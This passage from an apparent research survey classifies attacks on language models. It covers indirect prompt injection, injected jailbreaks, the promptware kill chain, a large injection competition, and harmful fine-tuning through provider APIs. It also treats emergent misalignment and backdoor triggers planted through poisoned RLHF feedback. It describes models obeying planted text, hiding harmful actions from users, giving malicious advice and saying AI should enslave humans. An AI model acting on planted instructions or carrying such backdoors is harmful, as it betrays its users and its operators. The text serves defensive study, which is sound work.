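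Source checks use information from outside the text. *RAGSentinel* argues that a defence that reads only the surface of a document examines only what the attacker controls. An attacker can make a false claim fluent and plausible, but may find it harder to fake where it came from. *ToxicRAG* (2026) lists tracing suspicious sources as a separate defence, alongside text filters and changes to the search. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's provenance records would serve the same purpose if operators kept them for retrieved documents as well as training data.

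A source check can still fail when an attacker changes a trusted source, because a false sentence added to Wikipedia, or by an employee to the company handbook, has the same source as the text around it. Catching such changes requires a record of who last edited a document and when, as well as the site or folder it came from.

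## Injected text that carries a jailbreak

Injected text can also contain a request that the model should refuse from anyone. Suppose an email assistant reads a message in which a stranger has written an instruction to send threats to everyone in the user's address book. The attack works only if the assistant treats the stranger's text as an instruction and then writes something its safety training should prevent, so it is both a prompt injection and a jailbreak.

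### Two failures that can occur separately

The email that gets the model to forward sales figures requires only the first of these failures, while the grandmother story requires only the second when it is sent to a model with no system prompt. Damianakis and Psounis add the example of an attacker forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor, which breaks the operator's rules but no safety rule.

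*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by the attacker's aim and by who controls the input. It describes the jailbreaker as "typically" the user, so someone else who plants a jailbreak in a web page could also count as a jailbreaker.

Planted text needs a jailbreak as well as an injection if the model would refuse the same request from the user, because the text then also has to defeat safety training. If the model would comply with the user, an injection is enough. This test gives no clear answer for requests that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as deleting files.

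A failed attack can still show which safeguard worked. An assistant may be summarising an email that contains an injected instruction to help with threats. If it replies that it can't help with threats, it has probably treated the injected text as a request, and only its safety training stopped it. If it summarises the email and mentions the strange instruction, it has kept data and instructions separate. A benchmark that records both replies simply as failed attacks doesn't capture this difference.

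### When the user became the victim

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by someone other than the person typing. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the two were the same. The researchers tested mock applications built on OpenAI's models, as well as Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in a user's browser. They placed the instructions in pages on their own computers to avoid exposing the public.

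In 2023, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but followed one that it read on a web page. A filter deleted answers partway through if they clearly broke the rules, but the model stayed in its assigned character in later replies. Microsoft's check on incoming text evidently covered web pages less well than user messages. The paper gives examples without success rates, so it shows that the combined attack was possible but not how reliable it was.

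A jailbreak carried by injected text also harms different people from one typed by the user. Someone who types a jailbreak to get help with a scam wants the answer, and the danger is to the people who later receive the scam. In one of Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations, the target was the user: planted text made Bing Chat tell them that they had won a gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. Rules against helping with fraud are relevant to both cases. In another demonstration, the chatbot tried to get a journalist, played by the researchers, to reveal their real name.

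The harm can spread from the user to people who have never used the assistant. Greshake and colleagues also built a mock email assistant that read a planted message and forwarded it to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then read it.

### A jailbreak through the attacker's own files

A jailbreak can arrive in a retrieved document even when no outsider is involved. In *PANDORA*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build by writing instructions and uploading files. They built four GPTs, one each for adult, abusive, privacy-violating and illegal content. They gave each GPT files containing forbidden material and instructed it to base its answers on those files. They then asked each GPT ten questions, several times each, and read the answers to judge whether they were relevant and detailed.

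The GPTs gave forbidden answers 64.3% of the time when they ran on GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of the time on GPT-4. Ordinary ChatGPT, given plain versions of the questions, did so 3.0% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 1.0% on GPT-4. The GPTs' rate on GPT-4 was 56% for privacy violations but 19% for adult content.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the GPTs had both special instructions and files that ordinary ChatGPT lacked. The files already contained much of what the researchers wanted the model to produce. The experiment still showed that safety training, which stopped nearly all the direct questions, was much less effective when the material came from a file.

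PANDORA, which Deng and colleagues call "RAG poisoning" and describe as an indirect jailbreak, is a jailbreak only. It defeats safety training but overrides nobody's instructions and changes no weights. Unlike the stranger who sent the email, the attacker built the GPT, wrote its instructions and uploaded the files. In this report's terms, the attacker was the operator, and the model did what the operator asked. The danger is to the public, as with a typed jailbreak. If a stranger slipped a file into another company's collection and the file made the company's bot produce the same material against the company's instructions, the attack would be an injection too.

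NIST instead lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection. This classification fits the stranger's file but not PANDORA, so knowing that a text came from a document is not enough to classify the attack.

### Injection and jailbreaking as stages of one attack

One proposal is to stop choosing between the two labels and treat them as steps. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that attacks called "prompt injection" have come to resemble malware, and propose the name "promptware". A kill chain, in computer security, is the series of steps by which an attack proceeds, and defenders use it to find places to interrupt the attack. This one has seven stages:

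1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context. Brodt and colleagues identify this stage with prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something it was trained or told not to do. They identify this stage with jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the model finds out what files and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text remains in memory or a document store and affects later sessions.
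5. Command and control: the model keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, applications or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or money.

Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in 2024, went through five of these stages. It arrived in an email, used role-play to get past the model's restrictions, and remained in the mailbox, where the assistant could retrieve it again. It then copied itself into outgoing messages and leaked data.

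Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 did. No case reached more than five. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by security researchers, so the figures show how capable attacks have become but don't measure how common they are.

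The scheme is better than a single label because it lets an attack like Morris II count as both an injection and a jailbreak. It also covers attacks that need only one of the two. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip or merge stages, and that an injection alone may be enough if it requests something the model would ordinarily do.

But these stages don't settle how to define the two terms. Brodt and colleagues count an injection as complete once the text is in the model's context, whether or not the model obeys it. By that definition, a user who types the grandmother story has carried out an injection as well as a jailbreak, which removes the distinction Willison wanted to keep. Their second stage is also broader than jailbreaking as this report defines it, because it includes breaking rules an operator wrote in the system prompt.

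In the paper's table of incidents, 22 of the 36 entries for the jailbreaking stage read "instruction override" or "control bypass". Only two are role-play jailbreaks, and three cases have no entry for the stage. Many of these attacks stole data through an assistant that was allowed to read it, which may not break any safety rule. Counting every entry in that column as a jailbreak would greatly overstate how often injected text defeats safety training.

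The kill chain is therefore more useful for planning defences than for deciding which label fits an attack. Brodt and colleagues offer it as an aid to thinking, not a strict classification.

### What a public competition measured

The largest set of recent results on planted instructions comes from a competition run by Gray Swan AI, a security company, with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded:

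8,648 ÷ 271,588 ≈ 3.2%

Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as sorting email, fixing code or using a website. The participant controlled part of one input the agent would read and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model checked whether its final reply kept the user unaware. An attempt had to pass both checks.

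The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A persistent attacker could still break a model with a low rate. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37.

Several conditions favoured the attackers. They could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for. The organisers also asked for the extra filters that vendors normally run to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues consider the results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack. The models date from 2025, and at least one successor did better. When the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

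Although the competition was large, its published rates don't show how often planted text defeats safety training, because they don't separate attacks that needed only an injection from those that may also have needed a jailbreak. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read. In another, it had to post a one-star review when the user had asked for five stars. A user could properly request either action, so these attacks needed only an injection. Other scenarios had a coding agent insert a backdoor into a program, which a model might refuse to do even for the user. The audit *Talk is (Not) Cheap* found that existing benchmarks don't test the combination of injection and jailbreak either.

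Some participants used jailbreak techniques for ordinary injections, such as presenting the task as a game or simulation, a familiar way to get past safety training. One group of nearly identical texts of this kind worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Greshake and colleagues had similarly used a jailbreak to make Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly. An attack can thus be worded like a jailbreak even when its goal breaks no safety rule, and anyone who classifies attacks by wording will put it in the wrong category.

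### Whether the two failures share a cause

If attackers can use the same techniques for both purposes, the model may be making the same mistake both times. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this idea in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Chat software marks each piece of text with a role, such as system, user, tool or the model's own reasoning. The researchers use "role confusion" for the mistake described earlier, in which a model judges a text's role by its style instead of its mark.

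Researchers put identical copies of neutral web passages under each of the marks that tell a model whose text it is reading, such as the user's or a tool's. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which mark a passage had. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the marks. The researchers then gave four models text that real users had written but marked it as tool output. The probe still rated it 76% to 88% likely to be user text.

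They next tried one kind of attack in two settings. The attack text imitated the model's own reasoning, which a model normally trusts.

In the jailbreak test, a user typed harmful requests from a standard set of 313. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of the plain requests or standard jailbreaks. Adding the imitation raised the rate to above 80% for three models and to between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models. In the injection test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained an order to upload a file of secrets. The ordinary injection succeeded 26% of the time on one model and at most 2% of the time on the others. The imitation raised the rate to between 56% and 70%.

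The probe could also predict which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 jailbreak attempts by how strongly the model took the planted text for its own reasoning. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. For 1,000 ordinary injections against agents, they measured how strongly the model took the injected instruction for the user's words, and the success rate rose with this measure from 2% to 70%.

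This is good evidence that one weakness can lead to both failures. The researchers also changed the texts' style or stated source while keeping the request the same, so the result is more than a chance correlation. But rewording can affect a model in other ways, and they used the probe only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

The shared cause explains only some jailbreaks. Ye and colleagues note that jailbreaking is broader than prompt injection, and they limit their claim to jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted role. The grandmother story doesn't imitate such a role, and the model can correctly identify the request as the user's and still give the wrong answer. Willison had argued for keeping the terms separate, but he filed a post about the research under both "jailbreaking" and "prompt-injection", which fits an attack that can serve either purpose.

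The two failures are different events, even if they have a common cause. The person typing received forbidden information in the jailbreak test, but would have lost their secrets to someone else in the injection test.

A common cause does affect how safe a system is against the combined attack. As an illustration, suppose that a model obeys planted text in 10% of attempts and that its safety training fails in 10%. If the failures are independent, both occur in

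0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1% of attempts. If the same misreading causes both, the combined rate could be as high as 10%. Separate tests of injection and jailbreaking can't tell an operator which figure is closer.

### What each defence addresses

The main defences act on different parts of the problem. One is to train models to rank the sources of their instructions, an idea that Eric Wallace and others introduced in 2024. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, use the ranking described earlier, from the provider down to tool results. They express the rule in terms of the answers that remain acceptable as the model goes down the ranking:

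Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answer satisfies both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is the set of answers that satisfy source i, and Bᵢ₋₁ is the set still allowed by the sources above it. If an operator limits a shop's bot to discussing the shop's products, a user can still ask for replies in Spanish, because the bot can follow both instructions. If the user asks for a poem about pirates, no answer satisfies both the user and the operator, so the bot ignores the request.

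Taken literally, the formula ranks instructions only when they conflict. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, an email that orders the assistant to forward sales figures might not conflict with that request, since the assistant could do both. The system therefore also needs a rule that emails and web pages have no authority to give instructions.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model generated messages meant to make it disobey. Its average score for following the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks, the score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model scored slightly lower on chat quality and user preference.

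The training also reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%, although its tasks excluded jailbreaks because programs can't grade them objectively. In this test, the safety policy was in the system prompt. A user who tries to get past such a policy is also trying to override a higher-ranking instruction, so training against overrides helps. The result doesn't show that the training also helps when a safety rule exists only in the model's weights.

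Ranking also depends on the model correctly identifying a text's source, which role confusion undermines. In a plain-language account of their research, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist attacks that imitate reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to discount text that sounds like reasoning, but that they still can't reliably identify its source.

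Another approach is to separate data from instructions in the software around the model. For example, the system can plan its actions from the user's request before it reads any outside text. A planted instruction then can't add a new action, such as sending an email. Brodt and colleagues point out that it may still change the details of a planned action, such as the contents of an email the user asked for. Stricter designs give untrusted text to a separate model, but Brodt and colleagues consider these costly to build and restrictive to use. None of this helps against a user's own jailbreak, because the system is supposed to follow the user's request.

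Classifiers for harmful content check the model's inputs or outputs and can catch forbidden material no matter who asked for it, as Bing Chat's output filter sometimes did. They are likely to miss the forwarded sales figures. A classifier that checks only the user's messages will also miss a jailbreak on a web page. The competition's organisers excluded such filters, so its results can't show how much they would have helped.

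| Defence | Injected order that breaks no safety rule | User's own jailbreak | Injected jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking instruction sources | Helps if the model recognises the source | Helps mainly when the safety rule is also a higher-ranking instruction | Helps if the model recognises the source |
| Separating data from instructions | Limits the actions that planted text can cause | Does not help | Limits actions, but planted text may still affect the content of an answer |
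| Classifying harmful content | Usually misses it | Helps if the content is recognisably harmful | Helps if the classifier checks outside text or the model's output |

An injected jailbreak has to get past both the separation of instructions from data and the content classifier, so an operator can stop it with either one. Either safeguard alone still leaves the operator exposed to other attacks, because a classifier can miss injected instructions that look harmless, and separation doesn't stop a user from typing a jailbreak directly.

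Whether it helps to ask the user to approve important actions depends even more directly on who the attacker is. An honest user can stop the assistant from sending threats to their contacts if the approval request describes the action accurately, but a user who typed the jailbreak will approve it.

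## Harmful fine-tuning through public APIs

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a model's safety training, on purpose or by accident. Several providers sell fine-tuning through public APIs, the interfaces that customers' software uses to reach a hosted model, so an ordinary customer can do this without holding a copy of the model. Unlike planted documents and injected instructions, fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

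Harmful fine-tuning through a public API resembles poisoning because the harmful material enters through training data. It also resembles a jailbreak because a customer who does it deliberately usually wants answers that the original model would refuse.

### How the service works

Suppose a shop wants a model to sort complaints by topic. The shop labels a few hundred complaints with the correct topics and uploads the file. The provider trains a copy of its model on these examples and hosts it for the shop. AWS's announcement *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes the copy as separate and accessible only to the customer. Any damage from fine-tuning stays in that copy, whereas poisoned pretraining data would affect everyone who uses the model.

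The customer has little control over the training itself. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's service and could change only one setting, the number of passes over the data. They could choose the examples freely, however. Each example has a system prompt *s*, a user message *u* and the reply *a* that the model should learn to give. Training on *m* examples looks for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

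Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original weights, and p is the probability that the changed model assigns to the uploaded reply. The sum gets smaller as those replies become more likely. No term in it rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so the effects of safety training survive only if the change in weights happens to leave them intact.

Providers usually don't repeat the safety training after each customer's fine-tuning job. According to the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), this is because repeating it would cost too much and might undo some of the customization that the customer paid for.

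Some services train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged. Google Cloud describes the result as a new model that combines the newly learned parameters with the original model. For classification, this should still count as altering the weights, because the customer's model uses parameters that were not in the model the provider tested.

### Ten examples in 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. The tuned model then complied with nearly any harmful request, including kinds the examples had not covered. They also largely removed the safeguards of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with at most 100 examples, whereas the developers' safety training had used thousands or millions.

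The researchers drew 11 categories of prohibited use from Meta's and OpenAI's policies and collected 30 harmful instructions for each, 330 in all. GPT-4 rated each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness scores rose in all 11 categories.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, though less. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary requests and helpful answers, and both became more likely to give harmful answers. They suggest that new training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or that the examples may push the model towards helpfulness at the expense of caution. In a policy brief on the study, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) warned that customers might compromise a model's safety just by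 customizing it.

Stanford HAI concluded that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Before research on harmful fine-tuning, keeping the weights secret had looked like a strong protection against tampering.

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of products being retired, gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in the experiment. The experiment's price and number of examples describe one service in 2023 and are not an estimate of what an attack would need today.

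### Why a customer may not notice the damage

Huang and colleagues examined what happens when only part of the fine-tuning data is harmful. They started with a version of Llama 2 that had no safety training and did that training themselves, so that they could track how much of its effect remained after fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples. Most came from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences that the model has to label as positive or negative, and the rest were harmful requests with harmful answers.

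As the harmful share of the fine-tuning data grew, the model gave more harmful answers. But it still labelled reviews almost as accurately as before, so a customer who tested only that task would have seen nothing wrong.

The researchers also compared the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a given text, before and after fine-tuning. With more harmful data, its loss on the safety examples rose, so it was forgetting the refusals it had learned. Training on harmful data alone also lowered its loss on harmful answers it had never seen, so it got better at producing harmful text in general. These two effects help to explain how a few examples can affect so many kinds of request.

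Fine-tuning on film reviews alone (SST-2) hardly changed the harmful score. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' finding about harmless data, because Alpaca trains a model to comply with open-ended requests, while SST-2 trains it to choose between two labels. Huang and colleagues also chose a low learning rate, which keeps each training step small, partly because it kept the harmful score from rising much. The risk from harmless data thus seems to depend on both the examples, which the customer chooses, and the training settings, which the provider mostly controls.

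### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Later work found damage beyond lost refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The tuned model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called this broad misbehaviour from narrow training "emergent misalignment".

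The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. A filter that inspects only the code would flag both datasets equally.

Emergent misalignment also differs from an ordinary jailbreak. Betley and colleagues compared their model, which was trained on flawed code, with one fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. Their model refused such requests much more often, even though it made harmful remarks that nobody had asked for. It could therefore pass a test that only counts refusals.

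*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect in further settings, including reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and models that had never had safety training. In models without safety training, the misbehaviour can't be the result of that training wearing off, which makes the question "Does the attack defeat safety training?" harder to answer. The most workable approach is to judge by the resulting behaviour. Safety training is meant to prevent malicious advice, so the answer is yes if a model that had such training gives it, even if the model still refuses most harmful requests.

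The basic problem persists in newer models. Microsoft (2026) warned that a model's safety behaviour can still shift when a customer fine-tunes it on a small amount of data.

### Who offers fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is phasing out the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues tested. Organizations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, OpenAI also stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027. Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

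For customers who still have access, OpenAI tests each model after training. Its developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists 13 test categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If a model fails too many tests in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. OpenAI also screens uploads. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes a message saying the moderation system rejected a training file because too many of its examples broke the usage policies. According to the guide, OpenAI still accepts files with as few as ten examples, the number Qi and colleagues used. Raising that minimum would probably do little, since attacks with up to 100 harmful examples also worked.

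Google made fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models on October 19, 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Customers can also train models on human preferences or with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program they choose rewards some answers over others. A harmful goal could then be in the scoring program rather than in any example answer, so anyone classifying such an attack should count the scoring program as part of the training data.

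AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova and Titan models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.3 for fine-tuning. Neither this list nor Google's overview of tuning describes an automatic safety check, although either company may run one. Google's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an evaluation after training, but it is optional and the customer decides what it measures.

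Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI models through its own cloud. In February 2026 it extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, as davevoutila (2026) announced on the company's blog in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. Because a model's developer and the company that fine-tunes it can be different firms with different rules, an incident report should name both. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, the system scans the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, then tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

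These checks also stop legitimate work. In Ayala (2025), *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a customer reports that Microsoft's scan rejected training data for violent content, which the customer said their classifier needed. Systems that recognise threats have to be trained on examples of them, so harmful text in an upload doesn't prove that the customer wants a harmful model. Tests on the finished model assess its behaviour more directly, but their results can be inconsistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer describes a dataset that passed the company's tests and later failed them with the same settings. A reply in the thread says that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this.

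### Four variants of the same change

The same weakened model can result from four quite different situations.

A customer may remove a model's safeguards and keep the model for private use. The customer is then the attacker, the operator and the only user, so the harm falls on whoever they go on to threaten or defraud, as with a typed jailbreak. Huang and colleagues describe another case, in which the customer wants to damage the provider. This customer weakens the model's safeguards and then prompts it for illegal content, so that the content comes from the provider's servers and the provider may be liable. Their survey mentions SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, as the kind of law that could create such liability. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024, but other laws could create the same motive.

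A customer can remove a model's safeguards and offer the altered model to the public. The main victims can differ between products, even when the weights are identical. If the customer presents the model as a homework helper, the main victims are its users, who may receive dangerous advice without knowing that anything is wrong. Third parties are more likely to be the main victims if the model attracts users because it answers anything.

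Since November 2026, Google has let companies that serve many people attach an anonymous identifier to each user's requests. Google can then trace a violation to one person without penalising the company's whole project. This helps an honest company with a few abusive users, but is much less useful when the company itself removed the safeguards, because the company supplies the identifiers.

An honest customer may upload a dataset that an attacker has altered. For example, a shop might fine-tune its bot on labelled complaints from a public website where the attacker had added harmful requests and answers. The attacker doesn't need an account with the provider. The shop doesn't get the model it paid for, and its users get a bot that no longer refuses harmful requests. The attacker could also plant a backdoor.

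A customer can accidentally weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on data that nobody has tampered with, so this case has no attacker. Qi and colleagues give the example of a developer who builds an educational chatbot for high school students, trusts the original model's safety training and takes no further precautions. The students may then see harmful content, and the developer may face legal claims.

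| Variant | Attacker | Main harmed party |
|---|---|---|
| Private use | The customer | Third parties, or the provider |
| Public deployment | The customer | Users or third parties |
| Tampered dataset | A stranger | The customer and its users |
| Accident | None | The customer and its users |

The research literature often puts all four under one heading. In Huang and colleagues' description of the threat, a customer uploads a dataset in which a fraction *p* of the examples is harmful, with

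p ≥ 0

and entirely harmless data is the special case p = 0. They call customers who upload harmful data by mistake "unintentional attackers", and consider this situation more common than deliberate attacks.

This makes sense when designing a defence, since the provider has to protect the model whatever the customer intended. It works badly in an incident report, because it would list as attackers both the shop with the tampered dataset, which was the victim, and the chatbot's developer, who did the harm by accident. An attack has to be deliberate, so the developer's accident is harmful fine-tuning but not an attack, and a survey that counts attacks should leave it out or list it separately.

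### What the three questions miss

The working questions have the same answers for all three attacks. Each attack defeats safety training, because the model now complies with requests it used to refuse, and each alters training data or weights. In the simple form described here, none overrides a trusted instruction. When a customer tunes the model for private use or public deployment, the customer is the operator, so the model's new behaviour is what the operator asked for. The shop's bot may answer harmful requests, but it can still follow the shop's system prompt. That attack would override a trusted instruction only if the stranger's examples had also taught the model to disobey the system prompt.

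All three attacks therefore belong in the row that the first section called "jailbreak by way of poisoning". The answers to the three questions record both the jailbreaking and the poisoning, so they are more informative than either label alone. Qi and colleagues describe their attackers' goal as jailbreaking, while Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, a toolkit for comparing defences, liken the method to classic data poisoning. NIST has a separate term, "fine-tuning circumvention".

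But the questions can't distinguish a customer who removed the safeguards from one who was deceived by a stranger, because they are about how an attack works, and both attacks work the same way. Classifying by access point as well would not help, because the harmful material enters through the training data in both cases. The cases differ in who put the material there and who is harmed.

Those differences determine what the provider should do next. It can suspend a customer who removed safeguards for private use. If that customer has deployed the model publicly, users may also need a warning about advice they have already received. The provider should help the deceived shop rather than suspend it, and warn other companies that downloaded the same dataset. After an accident, the provider may only have to repair the model and change its training settings.

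The provider can't always tell these cases apart, because two customers may upload the same file when only one of them knows what is in it. A report written soon after discovery may have to list the attacker as unknown or leave open whether there was one. It can still record with confidence that the training data was harmful and that the model's refusals weakened.

### Defences before, during and after fine-tuning

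Huang and colleagues set two goals for a defence. Resistance means that the model stays safe after fine-tuning, and stability means that it still learns the customer's task about as well as it would without the defence. As with defences for RAG systems, a good safety result alone is little evidence that a defence is useful.

Before fine-tuning, the provider can make the safety training harder to undo. Huang and colleagues' *Vaccine* method aims to limit how far later training shifts the model's internal representation of the safety examples. The shift was smaller than with ordinary safety training when the fine-tuning data contained the same share of harmful examples. The provider can also screen the uploaded data, as Microsoft and OpenAI do. Screening is especially useful when someone has tampered with an honest customer's dataset, because the customer will want to know. It can't stop fine-tuning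 on harmless data from accidentally weakening the safety training, and researchers have shown that harmful data can sometimes pass it.

During fine-tuning, the provider can mix refusals into the customer's examples or limit how the weights may change. Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. They changed the training formula so that fine-tuning could not easily shift those words. After training on harmful examples, a Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to about 5% of harmful requests, compared with about 89% under ordinary fine-tuning. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on a small model released in 2023. The method also requires the provider to control the training process, which it does when customers fine-tune through its API but not once it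 publishes the weights.

After fine-tuning, the provider can test the model's behaviour, as OpenAI does in its 13 categories. This can catch both deliberate and accidental damage, because it doesn't depend on the customer's intent or on whether the data looked harmful. It can still miss a backdoor. It can also miss emergent misalignment if the test includes only harmful requests, so a provider should also ask ordinary questions and check the answers for malicious advice.

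A provider that finds damage can try to repair the model instead of blocking it. Some methods identify the weight changes that cause unsafe answers and correct them. Others give the model a little more safety training. Wang and colleagues restored an emergently misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples, which suggests that even broad misbehaviour can be reversed with little training. Harmless examples can repair this kind of damage even though, in Qi and colleagues' experiments, they weakened the safety of an intact model. A provider would have to test the model again after a repair.

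| Stage | Main defences | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Stronger safety training; screening of uploaded data | Damage from data that looks harmless |
| During | Added refusals; limits on how the weights change | Harmful behaviour that the limits don't cover |
| After | Safety tests; repair of the weights | Backdoors and misbehaviour outside the tests |

Nobody can yet rank these defences reliably. Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 published within about a year and found that more than 60% used a combination of datasets that no other defence had used, so their results can't be compared directly. A defence that does well on film reviews with a few harmful examples may do badly on general instructions with many. To make results comparable, their toolkit runs defences on the same seven tasks, with 0%, 5% and 30% harmful data.

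The toolkit's attack success rate counts any reply without a refusal keyword as a successful attack, even if the reply is evasive or meaningless. Hossain and colleagues therefore also have a language model rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. The two measures can differ, particularly when fine-tuning has made a model less coherent, so a benchmark that reports only the attack success rate may overstate the damage.

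OpenAI's guide advises customers to run their own safety tests. The shop and the chatbot's developer have good reason to do so, because their own users are at risk. A customer who removed the safeguards on purpose has no such reason, so the provider's checks are the only ones left.

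## Backdoor triggers and adversarial suffixes

Because safety tests can miss a backdoor, a provider may first hear of a problem from an outsider, who reports that the model answers almost any harmful request that ends with a certain short string. The string may be the trigger for a backdoor that someone planted during training, or an adversarial suffix that an automated search found for a model nobody had tampered with.

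With either a backdoor trigger or an adversarial suffix, the user adds a string and the model complies. Both defeat safety training, and neither overrides a trusted instruction unless the operator's prompt also forbids the answer. They differ only on the third working question, because someone had to alter training data or weights to create the trigger. The trigger attack is therefore a jailbreak by way of poisoning, while the suffix is a clear jailbreak. The classification depends on the model's history, which the person who reports the string usually doesn't know.

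### How a trigger gets into feedback data

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a backdoor in safety training that uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a paid annotator writes a prompt, reads two answers and marks the less harmful one. A separate model that scores answers, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices. The developer then trains the chat model to write answers that get high scores.

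The attacker is one of the annotators and gives dishonest ratings when a prompt contains the trigger. They can't change the weights or write the model's answers. Let r(p, x) be the reward model's score for answer x to prompt p. Honest ratings teach it that

r(p, safe) > r(p, harmful)

The attacker wants the opposite order when the trigger *t* is present:

r(p + t, harmful) > r(p + t, safe)

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr used a public set of human ratings and models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Without poisoning, the smaller reward model preferred the safer answer in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. When they poisoned 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, that rate fell to 42.5% for prompts with the trigger. With 5% poisoned, it fell to 28%, so the model usually preferred the harmful answer. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at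 about 74%, so a routine check would have found nothing wrong.

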